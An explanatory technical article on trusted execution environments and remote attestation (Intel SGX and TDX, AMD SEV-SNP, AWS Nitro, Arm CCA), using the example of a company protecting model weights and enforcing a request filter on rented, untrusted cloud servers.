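# Remote attestation and trusted execution environments for enforcing policy on untrusted cloud hardware

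## Running code on a machine that someone else controls

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that protects a program, and the memory it uses, from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Remote attestation is a procedure that lets a distant party check which program is running inside a TEE. Cloud customers use the two together, checking the program before they send it their data or keys. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, calls this confidential computing in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). It defines the term as protecting data while a program works on them, by doing the work inside a hardware-based TEE that others can check by attestation.

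The example used throughout is a company that has trained a language model and wants to run it on a rented server in someone else's data centre. The company keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, encrypted. It wants only one serving program, which its engineers have read and approved, to ever be able to decrypt them. It also wants that program to follow a fixed rule, which is to check every request with a small filter before it reaches the model and refuse any request the filter flags.

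Keeping the weights secret concerns what other people can read, whereas applying the rule concerns what a program does on a machine whose administrator might prefer that it did something else. The model's users also have an interest, since their prompts pass through the same server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on this arrangement, describes a model owner, a data owner and a service provider, each of whom may treat the other two as possible attackers. The server need not belong to a cloud company. In the deployment that opens the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a business runs the model on its own machines, next to its confidential records, and the model's supplier has to worry about the machine's owner.

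Customers usually get these guarantees by contract. An incident in November 2026 at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to many companies that run models, showed the limits of that approach. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the security firm Dragos caught the three providers by planting two million decoy secrets in prompts. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from its list of those that keep no customer data, some of them only as a precaution. Customers could not check for themselves whether that promise was kept. A TEE would have helped protect the prompts from thieves in the server's system software, but not from thieves inside the serving program.

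### Why encrypted disks and connections leave a gap

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use (in a computer's memory while a program works on it). Encryption has protected disks and networks for years. In the example, the weights are encrypted on their way to the server and on its disk. But to answer a request, the processor has to multiply the unencrypted weights by numbers derived from the prompt, so the weights, the prompt and usually the decryption key end up in memory in readable form. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes this gap in its account of a recent commercial product.

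Cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but they are very slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) cites about five minutes per token, roughly a word, for a leading method on a seven-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. TEEs instead let the processor work on decrypted data and are designed to prevent anything else from reading it.

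On a cloud server, the obvious candidate for "something else" is the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. A virtual machine's memory is just a portion of the server's memory, and the hypervisor decides which portion. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on one TEE design (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the hypervisor can read and write any of that memory, change which physical memory each address maps to, inject interrupts, and pause, copy or resume the virtual machine at will. It also acts as the virtual machine's disk and network card. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can therefore steal the weights with one memory dump. Defeating the rule takes slightly more work. The attacker overwrites the instruction that tests the filter's answer, and the program then serves everything, while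 the approved file on the disk remains unchanged.

### Who can interfere

The table lists the people who might do such things. It roughly follows the attackers described in the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, but puts firmware (the low-level software that starts a machine and runs its components) in a separate row.

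| Who | What they could do on an ordinary server | Do TEE designs aim to stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant, a customer on the same machine | Break out of their own virtual machine, or infer secrets from shared parts of the processor | Break-outs, yes; inference only in part |
| Cloud administrator, through the hypervisor | Copy the weights, alter the program, feed it old data | Yes, this is the main purpose |
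| Whoever controls the host's boot firmware | Subvert the hypervisor from below, or swap the program before it starts | Yes, but the chip maker's own firmware remains trusted |
| Technician in the data centre | Probe or tamper with memory chips and wiring | Only simple attacks, and vendors differ |
| Chip maker, or someone in its supply chain | Build in a back door, or copy the keys that vouch for the chip | No |

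Treating the administrator as hostile is a worst-case assumption, not a judgment about any particular cloud company. It also covers an intruder with a stolen password. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey, assumes the attacker controls the whole system software stack, from bootloader to hypervisor, and that much is standard in the literature.

There is much less agreement about whether to defend against a technician with physical access to the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium includes some physical attacks in its scope, such as eavesdropping on the wires between chips. Asad and colleagues exclude that kind of attack on a running AMD machine, and ANSSI reads the vendors' security targets as excluding physical attacks altogether. Excluding them is slightly odd, because the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building.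 Under AMD's model, as the primer describes it, this company is trusted as keeper of the hardware but not as operator of the software. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) starts from the same split. The split makes sense if the concern is a rogue employee with a remote login, but if the concern is the company itself, it takes for granted most of the trust that is in question.

ANSSI concludes that customers who consider their provider potentially hostile should not rely on confidential computing at all, and should find a provider they trust or use their own hardware. It still recommends the technology as an extra layer of defence. Anthropic sounds far more confident in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which describes trust that is "cryptographically guaranteed". They differ partly because they have different adversaries in mind. A TEE makes casual or bulk snooping by an administrator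 much harder, but ANSSI is considering a determined administrator mounting a targeted attack, and it points out that researchers have regularly bypassed these protections for ten years.

### What remains to be trusted

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes nearly everything: the processor, the boot firmware, the hypervisor, the host's operating system, and the customer's own operating system and program. A TEE is meant to remove the boot firmware, hypervisor and host operating system from the TCB, leaving the processor with its maker's firmware and whatever runs inside the protected domain.

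That is a real reduction, though Asad and colleagues acknowledge that it replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in the chip maker. The reduction can also be smaller than it looks, because cloud providers often place their own code inside the protected domain, such as the firmware that starts the virtual machine. ANSSI complains that customers frequently cannot inspect this code. The serving program also stays in the TCB, so if a malformed request can crash its filter and let the prompt through, the hardware protections will not prevent it.

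### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Confidentiality means that nobody outside the TEE can read what is inside it. In the example, the TEE contains the weights, prompts, answers and decryption key.

Integrity means that nobody outside can change the program or its data without being detected. Allen and colleagues write it as an equation, Output = Program(Input), meaning that the user receives the answer the approved program computes from their request. The filter rule depends mainly on this guarantee, since a host that cannot read the weights could still do harm by skipping the filter. Confidentiality also depends on integrity. Allen and colleagues give the example of a medical question sent over a perfectly private channel to a program that someone has altered to forward every prompt to an insurance company.

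Freshness is the assurance that data or evidence is current, not a replayed old copy. Encryption does not guarantee it, because yesterday's ciphertext (encrypted data) decrypts just as well as today's. For example, a serving program might bar any user who trips the filter three times and keep the count encrypted on the server's disk. The host cannot read the count or forge a new one, but it can restore yesterday's copy of the disk, erasing any violations recorded since then. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, list freshness with confidentiality and integrity as properties a misbehaving host can attack in data moving to and from a disk or network card. They add that a host may also supply the wrong time, so a program cannot rely on the clock to tell whether something is old.

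The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE by data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. The definition does not include freshness, and the consortium calls replay a grey area that some vendors address and others do not. A product can therefore meet the definition and still let a user replay an old, clean record.

Trusted execution environments do not guarantee availability, because the host allocates processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can always switch the machine off. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a reference design for serving models in these environments, explicitly leaves launch and availability to the platform operator but denies the operator access to the weights, keys and prompts.

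Because the host controls the power and the network, it can more easily defeat rules that require an action than rules that forbid one. Cutting the power can't break the rule "Never answer a request that the filter flags", because a program that is off answers nothing. But the host can break the rule "Report every flagged request to the model owner within the hour" by unplugging the network and letting the program carry on. A designer can turn some duties of this kind into prohibitions. For instance, the draft format in the Agentic AI Foundation's article requires the program to renew its authorisation at intervals, and to stop serving and wipe its key if it fails to, though this needs a clock that the host cannot set.

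### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Attestation uses a much older cryptographic tool, the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. AMD's is 384 bits, or 48 bytes. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. The model owner can therefore recognise its approved program by the hash alone.

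A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed it and that the message has not changed since.

A certificate is a signed statement of whose public key a given key is. Certificates form a chain in which the chip maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs one for an individual chip's key. A customer who already has the root's public key, and trusts it, can use this chain to check a signature from a chip they have never seen.

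### From security chips to confidential GPUs

The oldest hardware in this line is the trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that holds keys and a running record of hashes. In measured boot, each piece of start-up software hashes the next piece before starting it, and the TPM folds that hash into its record:

new record = H(old record, hash of the next piece)

H is the hash function, so the final value depends on every piece and on their order. A TPM can sign this value to report what started, but it does not protect the software while it runs. Arm's TrustZone brought an isolated "secure world" to phone processors in 2005, without built-in attestation, according to Niemi, Sovio and Ekberg in *Towards Interoperable Enclave Attestation*. Intel's SGX followed in 2015 with enclaves, TEEs that hold a single application or part of one. (Many authors use "enclave" for any TEE.) These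 early designs had little memory and needed purpose-built software. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* contrasts them with the confidential virtual machine (CVM), a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine and runs ordinary programs. AMD introduced its first version, SEV, in 2017 and strengthened it as SEV-SNP in 2021; Intel's counterpart is TDX. Large models do their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which are outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's confidential mode for its H100 GPU, generally available since June 2024, extended the protection to that chip. Each expansion made the technology easier to use, but the move from enclaves to whole virtual machines also put far more code inside the protected area.

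### The chain that enforcement depends on

With these parts, the model owner's two wishes come down to six steps.

1. Isolate. The processor sets up a protected domain for the serving program, which the host's software can start and stop but should be unable to read or change.
2. Measure. The hardware hashes the code and configuration that the host loads into the domain. The result is the measurement.
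3. Sign. The chip signs the measurement, together with facts about its own state, using an attestation key that chains to the maker's root certificate. The signed statement is the evidence.
4. Verify. A verifier, either the model owner or a service acting for it, checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash of the program that the engineers approved.
5. Bind to a connection. The verifier makes sure that the program at the far end of its network connection is the one that the evidence describes. Otherwise a host could pass along genuine evidence from a TEE somewhere else.
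6. Release a key. Whoever holds the key to the weights encrypts it so that only this program can open it.

The model owner never controls the server, but it can enforce its policy at the last step by withholding the key. If the administrator removes the filter before launch, the program's hash changes, the verifier rejects it, and the server has only encrypted weights that it cannot use. The Agentic AI Foundation's article includes a small trial of this logic using the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for such release policies. A key service released a placeholder key to a program with the approved measurement and refused a program whose measurement was not on the list. The trial used synthetic evidence, so it tested the decision rule but not the hardware. The format's public demo also uses synthetic evidence, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *A new open standard locks AI weights to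 approved hardware*.

Even with perfect hardware, the chain cannot show the model owner that a program behaves well. Niemi and colleagues give three conditions for safely trusting a remote program: the relying party (whoever acts on the result, here the holder of the key) can identify it, it runs shielded from outside influence, and there are grounds for believing that it behaves well. Measurement and signature identify the program, and isolation shields it. The grounds for believing that it behaves well have to come from somewhere else, such as engineers who read the code before they approved its hash. If they missed a function that exports the weights, the program will pass every check, receive the key and still be able to export the weights.

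## How processors isolate a workload and measure it at launch

The host must help build an isolated domain and load a program into it, even though the domain will then exclude the host. Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP handle this in broadly the same way. The host chooses the memory and asks for each piece of the program to be added. A component that the host cannot alter carries out these requests, records what was loaded and afterwards enforces the isolation. In SGX that component is the processor itself, through special instructions. In TDX it is a program from Intel, and in SEV-SNP it is a second, much smaller processor on the same chip.

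### Intel SGX: special instructions build the enclave

A machine with SGX reserves a region of memory for enclaves, and the operating system decides which pages of that region each enclave gets. (A page is a block of memory, usually 4,096 bytes.)

The operating system then runs a fixed sequence of instructions. ECREATE opens an empty enclave and starts its measurement. EADD copies in one page, and EEXTEND adds 256 bytes of that page to the measurement, so measuring a whole page takes sixteen EEXTEND instructions. EINIT closes the enclave and fixes the measurement. According to Linux kernel documentation, EINIT also requires a signature over the measurement, and the processor cannot execute code inside the enclave until EINIT has run.

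Although the operating system issues the instructions, the processor computes the hash and keeps it where software cannot change it. From then on, the processor blocks any attempt to reach the enclave's pages from outside. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that one key encrypts every enclave on the machine and that the data are unencrypted in the processor's caches. Access checks therefore keep enclaves apart from each other and from the operating system, while encryption protects data that leave the chip for the memory modules.

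### Intel TDX: a trusted module takes over part of the hypervisor's job

A virtual machine needs much more management than an enclave, and the hypervisor normally does all of it. Intel moved the security-critical part of that work into the TDX module, a program that runs in a special processor mode, which the hypervisor can enter only through a fixed set of calls. The launch goes roughly as follows, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), a review by Google engineers Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues.

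1. The hypervisor hands over some memory for the new machine's records and picks an unused key number.
2. The module has the processor generate a random encryption key for that number. The key never leaves the encryption hardware.
3. The hypervisor supplies the initial pages. The module copies each one into private memory, and the memory controller encrypts it on the way.
4. The hypervisor asks the module to measure the contents, again in blocks of 256 bytes.
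5. The hypervisor asks the module to finalise the measurement. Only then can the virtual machine run.

Every virtual machine also needs page tables, which translate the addresses it uses into locations in physical memory. On an ordinary server the hypervisor writes a set of these tables, so it could replace the page that holds the filter without touching the page's contents. TDX encrypts the secure page tables for private memory with the virtual machine's own key, and only the module can edit them. The module also records the owner of each physical page, so that no page belongs to two virtual machines. The hypervisor keeps an ordinary set of tables for memory that the virtual machine deliberately shares for disk and network traffic.

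TDX hardware stores an owner bit for every 64-byte line of memory. If the hypervisor reads a private line, it gets zeros. It can still overwrite the line, but doing so clears the bit, and the TDX module permanently shuts down the virtual machine the next time the machine reads that line. TDX detects such tampering rather than preventing it, but the host gains little because it could have switched the machine off anyway.

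### AMD SEV-SNP: a security processor and a table of owners

AMD gives the work to the platform security processor, a small Arm core with its own memory that runs firmware signed by AMD. According to *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde), this processor starts before any of the main cores. The hypervisor sends it commands through a mailbox interface.

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) sets out those commands. The security processor first checks the host against the virtual machine's policy, which can, for example, forbid cores from running two threads at once, and sets the measurement to zero. The hypervisor then identifies each filled page in turn, and the security processor hashes the page, encrypts it in place and assigns it to the virtual machine. No software on the main cores can write to the page during these steps, so the host cannot have one version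 hashed and another encrypted. At the end, the customer can supply a signed block containing the expected measurement, which the security processor accepts only if that value matches the actual measurement.

Earlier versions of SEV relied mainly on encryption and, according to AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP, assumed that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious. A malicious hypervisor could corrupt encrypted memory or replace it with an old copy without having the key. SEV-SNP's central rule is that a virtual machine reading a private page must get either the value it last wrote there or an error.

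The reverse map table enforces most of this rule. Ordinary page tables map a virtual machine's addresses to physical pages. The reverse map table has an entry for each physical page that records the page's owner and the address the owner should use for it. The processor checks the table on every write and whenever a virtual machine reads its own private pages, and it blocks any access that does not match the entry.

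Suppose the filter is at address A, in physical page X. The hypervisor registers a different page, Y, for address A in the reverse map table and edits the ordinary page tables so that A maps to Y. But every new entry in the reverse map table starts out marked "not validated", and only the virtual machine can change that mark. When the virtual machine next uses address A, the processor raises an error. Because the virtual machine has already validated A, it can treat the error as an attack by the host and stop. This defence works only if the customer's kernel, running inside the virtual machine, never validates the same address twice.

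The reverse map table is stored in ordinary memory and protected by its own entries, so something else has to protect it during set-up. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) calls this a Catch-22. AMD assigns protection during set-up to the security processor, and both *RMPocalypse* and *FABRICKED* describe attacks on that phase.

| | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allocates memory? | Operating system | Hypervisor | Hypervisor |
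| What encrypts it? | Memory controller, with one key for all enclaves | Memory controller, with a key per virtual machine | Memory controller, with a key per virtual machine; the security processor encrypts the launch pages |
| What records the measurement? | Processor | TDX module | Security processor |
| What blocks the hypervisor afterwards? | Access checks in the processor | Owner bits and secure page tables | Encryption against reading, the reverse map table against writing |

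### How one changed byte alters the measurement

All three designs build the measurement as a chain, much as a TPM does. In AMD's version, leaving out some minor fields, each page changes it like this:

new measurement = SHA-384(old measurement, hash of the page's contents, page type, permissions, address)

The hash function here is SHA-384, but a toy version with small numbers shows how the chain behaves. In the toy version, a single number represents everything about a page. To add a page, the processor multiplies the old measurement by 10, adds the page's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The launch image has three pages, and the host changes one byte of the filter, which changes the number for the filter's page from 45 to 46.

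| Page | Page's number | Measurement, approved program | Measurement, altered filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before loading | | 0 | 0 |
| Boot code | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Filter | 45, altered to 46 | 68 | 69 |
| Starting register values | 78 | 79 | 89 |

The change affects the final value even though the last page is identical. In the toy version, the host could bring the total back to 79 by changing the last page's number from 78 to 68. With SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find a page that restores the original hash.

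If the host leaves a page's contents out of the measurement, the result also won't match the reference value. SEV-SNP lets a hypervisor load a page as "unmeasured", but that label and the page's address still go into the hash. The TDX module hashes the address of every page it adds, whether or not the hypervisor then has it measure the contents.

For a CVM, the launch measurement usually covers only the virtual firmware, the code that starts the virtual machine. On TDX, the kernel and the serving program load later, and software inside the virtual machine records them by extending four further registers as the machine boots. *Intel TDX Demystified* describes the usual arrangement, in which one register covers the firmware's settings, the next covers the kernel and its start-up options, and a third covers applications. A model owner who checks only the launch measurement therefore learns which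 firmware started, but nothing about the filter. SEV-SNP's launch measurement has the same limit, and software inside the virtual machine can use a virtual TPM to measure what loads later.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra et al., 2026) describes a system that uses the full chain on machines owned by anonymous providers. The system calculates the expected measurements before it ships a virtual machine. If the provider changes the firmware, kernel or initial file system, the measurements don't match and the disk stays locked.

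According to AMD's white paper, the launch image starts out unencrypted and should contain no secrets, so the weights have to arrive after launch in encrypted form.

### Which firmware each vendor trusts

Both vendors exclude UEFI, the start-up firmware that succeeded the BIOS, from the TCB because it comes mainly from the motherboard's maker and the cloud company can change it. AMD's TCB consists of the processor hardware, its microcode (updatable internal instructions) and the security processor's firmware. Intel's consists of the processor hardware and microcode, the TDX module, two small loaders that check and install the module, and some Intel-signed enclaves that help with attestation.

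On an AMD server, the signed security firmware and the unsigned UEFI come in the same image. Schlüter and colleagues replaced one UEFI component with their own code, and SEV-SNP still switched on. AMD intended this, since SEV-SNP's protection is not supposed to depend on UEFI. But UEFI also configures parts of the hardware that route memory traffic, and a wrong setting could undermine everything above it, so trusted code has to check those settings.

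The Google reviewers describe Intel's check, MCHECK, as "undocumented, closed source, and complex", and could not examine it because the source code was unavailable. Schlüter and colleagues gave up analysing Intel's checks for similar reasons and turned to AMD. The lack of published attacks on MCHECK is therefore weak evidence that it is sound.

The TDX module's source code is public, but customers must still trust that Intel compiled the signed version from it. Swidowski and colleagues count 34,862 more lines in version 1.5 than in version 1.0, and attribute the increase to features such as live migration (moving a running virtual machine to another server). They also found a flaw that let a hypervisor fully compromise a protected virtual machine. Intel has since fixed the flaw.

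### Enclave or confidential virtual machine?

An SGX enclave can be very small. Its TCB is the processor and its firmware, plus one application and its libraries. A CVM adds an entire operating system, including drivers and background services. For instance, Patidar and colleagues ship a complete Ubuntu system with GPU drivers.

In return, a CVM runs ordinary applications unchanged, although its kernel must be modified to mark which memory it shares with the host and to treat everything that arrives there as suspect. Frameworks such as SCONE can also run unmodified applications in enclaves, but they bring more code into the enclave to do so.

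The larger TCB can include software that gives an administrator access to the workload's data. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a fleet of machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. The hardware doesn't block the command because it goes to software that belongs to the approved image. In the example of the rented server, the engineers who approve the measurement would have to notice this management software and remove or restrict it. Schambach and colleagues instead measure the application separately and give the keys only to the application. They also disable memory dumps so that an administrator who gets in cannot copy the keys out.

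### AWS Nitro Enclaves and Arm CCA

Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), are small virtual machines. A customer splits off some processor cores and memory from a rented server, and the AWS hypervisor isolates them from the rest of the server. The enclave has no disk or outside network connection, only a local channel to that server. The hypervisor also provides the measurement, and AWS, not a chip maker, vouches for it.

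The design keeps out the customer's own administrators and anyone who breaks into the customer's main server. AWS remains in the TCB because the isolation is enforced by the hypervisor, which SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP treat as hostile. The design is therefore no use to a model owner who distrusts AWS. It could suit one whose client runs the model in the client's own AWS account, if owner and client both trust AWS more than they trust each other.

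Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is closer to TDX. It adds two worlds, "realm" and "root", to TrustZone's normal and secure ones. Confidential virtual machines run in the realm world. A small monitor in the root world records which world each page of memory belongs to, in a table the hypervisor cannot edit. Commercial clouds already sell TDX and SEV-SNP, but as of 2026 Schlüter and colleagues describe Arm CCA only as specified and soon to be deployed in production.

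### Memory encryption that repeats itself

Server chips from Intel encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a standard method for encrypting data in place without making them any longer. It works on blocks of 16 bytes, four to each 64-byte line:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the readable block, C is the ciphertext, E is encryption with the secret key, and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. T is a number the hardware computes from the block's address with a second key, so the same data encrypt differently at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always give the same ciphertext. AMD confirms that its chips have this property too.

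Suppose the serving program stores the filter's latest verdict in a block that is otherwise all zeros, with 0 for "pass" and 1 for "flagged". Only two ciphertexts can appear at that address. An attacker who can see them sends one harmless prompt and one forbidden prompt, and notes which ciphertext follows each. The attacker can then read the verdict on every other user's prompt without the key. The same attack works on any block with few possible values. In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) suggests mixing in a random value that changes at every write, which requires extra storage.

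On TDX, the hypervisor gets zeros when it reads private memory. On SEV-SNP, it can normally read the ciphertext of private pages, unless the machine supports a newer feature called ciphertext hiding and has it switched on. Neither measure stops someone from reading the ciphertext with an interposer, a device that sits on the wires between processor and memory.

### The counter tree that server chips gave up

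The original SGX, made for desktop and laptop chips, had stronger memory protection. Each time the processor wrote a line of enclave memory, it incremented a counter for that line and used it in both the encryption and a short authentication code. Writing the same data twice therefore produced different ciphertexts. To stop an attacker from restoring an old line along with its old code and counter, SGX protected the counters with further counters, in a tree whose top level was stored inside the chip. An attacker outside the chip could not roll back the top level, so the processor would detect the mismatch.

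The tree slowed memory reads, because reading one line could mean fetching several levels of counters as well. It also limited how much memory could be protected. According to Intel, the older server chips with this design had 256 MB of protected memory, while the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors, which use AES-XTS, support 512 GB per processor. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB, more than fifty times what the old design could hold. According to Johnson and colleagues, each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, so reaching 512 GB that way would have taken about four more levels, and Intel removed the tree instead.

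Intel added two lower-overhead defences against software attacks. A spare bit next to each line of memory marks the line as belonging to an enclave, and trusted firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses map to the same memory location. Neither defence protects against someone who can write directly to the memory modules. The table combines the guarantees listed by Intel and by Johnson and colleagues.

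| Protection against | Original SGX | Server SGX and TDX, standard mode | Server SGX and TDX, cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, altering or replaying by software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading by physical attack | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Altering by physical attack | Yes | No | Partial |
| Replaying by physical attack | Yes | No | No |

Intel offers a cryptographic integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores (Intel, 2025). This mode stores a 28-bit authentication code with each line of memory. The processor computes the code from the ciphertext, the address, the owner bit and a secret key, none of which shows when the line was written. An attacker who copies a line and its code can therefore put both back later and pass the check.

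AMD similarly leaves attacks on the wires of a running machine out of scope, although its reverse map table stops a hypervisor from replaying memory. *SecScale*, an academic proposal for restoring replay protection, reports that no design from industry or academia in the previous three years had combined it with large protected memory on generic hardware.

Current server chips therefore prevent software from replaying old memory contents, but not an attacker with physical access. If the serving program keeps its count of a user's violations only in memory, a hypervisor cannot restore an earlier count. A technician with a suitable interposer could restore the memory line that held yesterday's count, and the processor would decrypt it as if it were current.

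## How attestation evidence is signed and verified

The measurement taken on the rented server reaches the model owner over a network that the host controls, so a dishonest host could send the approved hash even if it had loaded a different program. To prevent this, the chip signs the measurement with a key that the host cannot read, and the model owner checks the signature before releasing anything.

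### Who produces, checks and uses the evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has a common vocabulary for this exchange. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes an architecture called RATS (remote attestation procedures) and names each party by its role.

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The virtual machine with the serving program, and the hardware that measures it |
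| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | Intel or AMD |
| Reference-value provider | Supplies the values that approved software should have | The model owner's engineers for the program, the chip maker for its firmware |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against endorsements and reference values | A service that the model owner runs or hires |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | Whoever holds the key to the weights |

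One organisation can fill several roles. A model owner with enough expertise could supply the reference values, run the verifier and hold the key, leaving only the endorsement to the chip maker.

When the verifier and the relying party are separate, evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model puts less load on the verifier, but the attester can store a result and present it later, so the relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept.

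The host can still launch the wrong program. AMD says attestation "delays and delegates the security decision" to the virtual machine's owner.

### From nonce to signed quote

On Intel TDX, the signed evidence is called a quote. The steps below combine Intel's description of how a server produces a quote with the verifier's part of the exchange.

1. The verifier picks a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and sends it to the serving program.
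2. The program asks the TDX module for a report and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own data, including the nonce.
3. The module and the processor fill in the measurements and the state of the platform. They add a code that only this processor can compute.
4. The program passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel-signed SGX enclave on the same server. The quoting enclave uses the code to confirm that the report comes from this machine, then signs it. The signed report is the quote.
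5. The program sends the quote to the verifier, which checks the signature, the patch level, the measurements and the nonce.

AMD's version needs no extra enclave, because the security processor writes and signs the report itself.

The body of a TDX quote is 584 bytes long. Intel lists its fields, and these matter most to a verifier:

| Field | Size | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware version | 16 bytes | Security version numbers of the TDX components |
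| Attributes | 8 bytes | Settings of the virtual machine, including the debug flag |
| Launch measurement | 48 bytes | Hash of the initial contents |
| Four runtime registers | 48 bytes each | Hashes of what loaded later, such as the kernel and the serving program |
| Report data | 64 bytes | Whatever the program supplied, such as a nonce or a hash of its public key |

The signature follows the body and covers all of these fields, so the host cannot change a version number or swap a nonce without invalidating the signature.

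A verifier needs to check the debug flag separately from the measurement. Chip makers provide a debug mode so that developers can inspect a protected program, and in that mode the host can read the program's memory. Turning on debug mode does not change the measurement, so a verifier that compared only hashes would accept the approved program even when the administrator could read its memory.

The runtime registers are only as reliable as the software that writes to them. An unapproved firmware image could record the expected hashes but load something else, so a verifier has to approve the launch measurement before relying on the register values.

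If the model runs on a GPU, the verifier needs evidence from that chip too. In the NVIDIA procedure that Schambach and colleagues describe, software inside the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU signs its report with a key it generates at start-up, and a permanent identity key inside the device certifies the start-up key. The verifier then compares the GPU's measurements with values NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware.

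### Intel's chain of keys

A verifier should trust a signature only if it has evidence that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. Intel provides this evidence through a chain of three links. The quoting enclave generates an attestation key, which it uses to sign quotes. A second Intel enclave certifies the attestation key with the provisioning certification key (PCK), which is specific to the machine. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK under its own root certificate.

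Gramine is an open-source tool for running ordinary programs in enclaves. According to its documentation, *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, the second enclave signs the attestation key only once, during the machine's initial setup. After that, the server can produce any number of quotes without contacting Intel.

Intel must confirm that a server is genuine before certifying its keys, so each server must register. The start-up firmware creates a file that describes all the processors in the machine and contains their shared keys, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them. The service uses this file to check that the processors are genuine, then issues the PCK certificate. The server must be registered again if a processor is added or replaced.

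### AMD's versioned keys

AMD builds the patch level into the signing key itself. As Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains, the security processor derives the key from a secret unique to the chip and four version numbers:

signing key = derive(chip secret, bootloader version, security-processor operating system version, SEV-SNP firmware version, microcode version)

AMD calls the resulting key the versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). To check a report, a verifier sends the chip's identifier and the four version numbers to AMD's key service and gets back a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate chains to AMD's root key and, according to an IETF wiki page on the service, lists the version numbers.

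Suppose version 6 of the firmware has a flaw that lets a hypervisor take control of the security processor, and AMD fixes it in version 7. A dishonest host keeps running version 6. If the chip had a single permanent signing key, the compromised firmware could write "7" in its report and sign it, and the verifier could not tell. With a different key for each firmware version, the signature matches only the certificate for version 6, so a verifier that requires version 7 rejects the report.

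A chip running version 7 can compute the keys for version 7 and all earlier versions, but not for later ones. Access to the earlier keys is explained by enclaive, a confidential-computing company, as a way to carry secrets over from an old version to a new one. The limit on later keys holds only if the firmware never has access to the chip secret, since anyone who has it can derive the key for any version.

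AMD also offers cloud companies a different signing key, derived from a seed that AMD keeps for each company. A report signed with this key identifies the cloud company that enrolled the machine, but not the individual chip.

### Refusing unpatched machines

Intel ties keys to versions as well. Its certification service issues a separate PCK certificate for each patch level of a machine. The verifier compares the versions in the certificate and the quote with a list that Intel publishes and revises when it fixes a flaw.

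Intel's verification library can return "OK", "out of date", or "configuration needed", among other results. "Configuration needed" means the firmware is current but a hardware setting leaves a known weakness open. For both of these non-"OK" results, the signature is valid, and Intel lets the relying party decide whether to accept the evidence. Only a few results, such as an invalid signature or a revoked key, are outright failures. Gramine rejects everything except "OK" unless the operator overrides it, and the setting that allows outdated machines is marked "insecure" in its name.

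Some AMD processors did not properly check signatures on microcode, so an attacker with administrator privileges could load malicious microcode. AMD issued a fix and told customers that a confidential virtual machine could confirm from its attestation report that the host had installed it. Without version information in the report, customers would have had to rely on the cloud company's assurance that the fix was in place.

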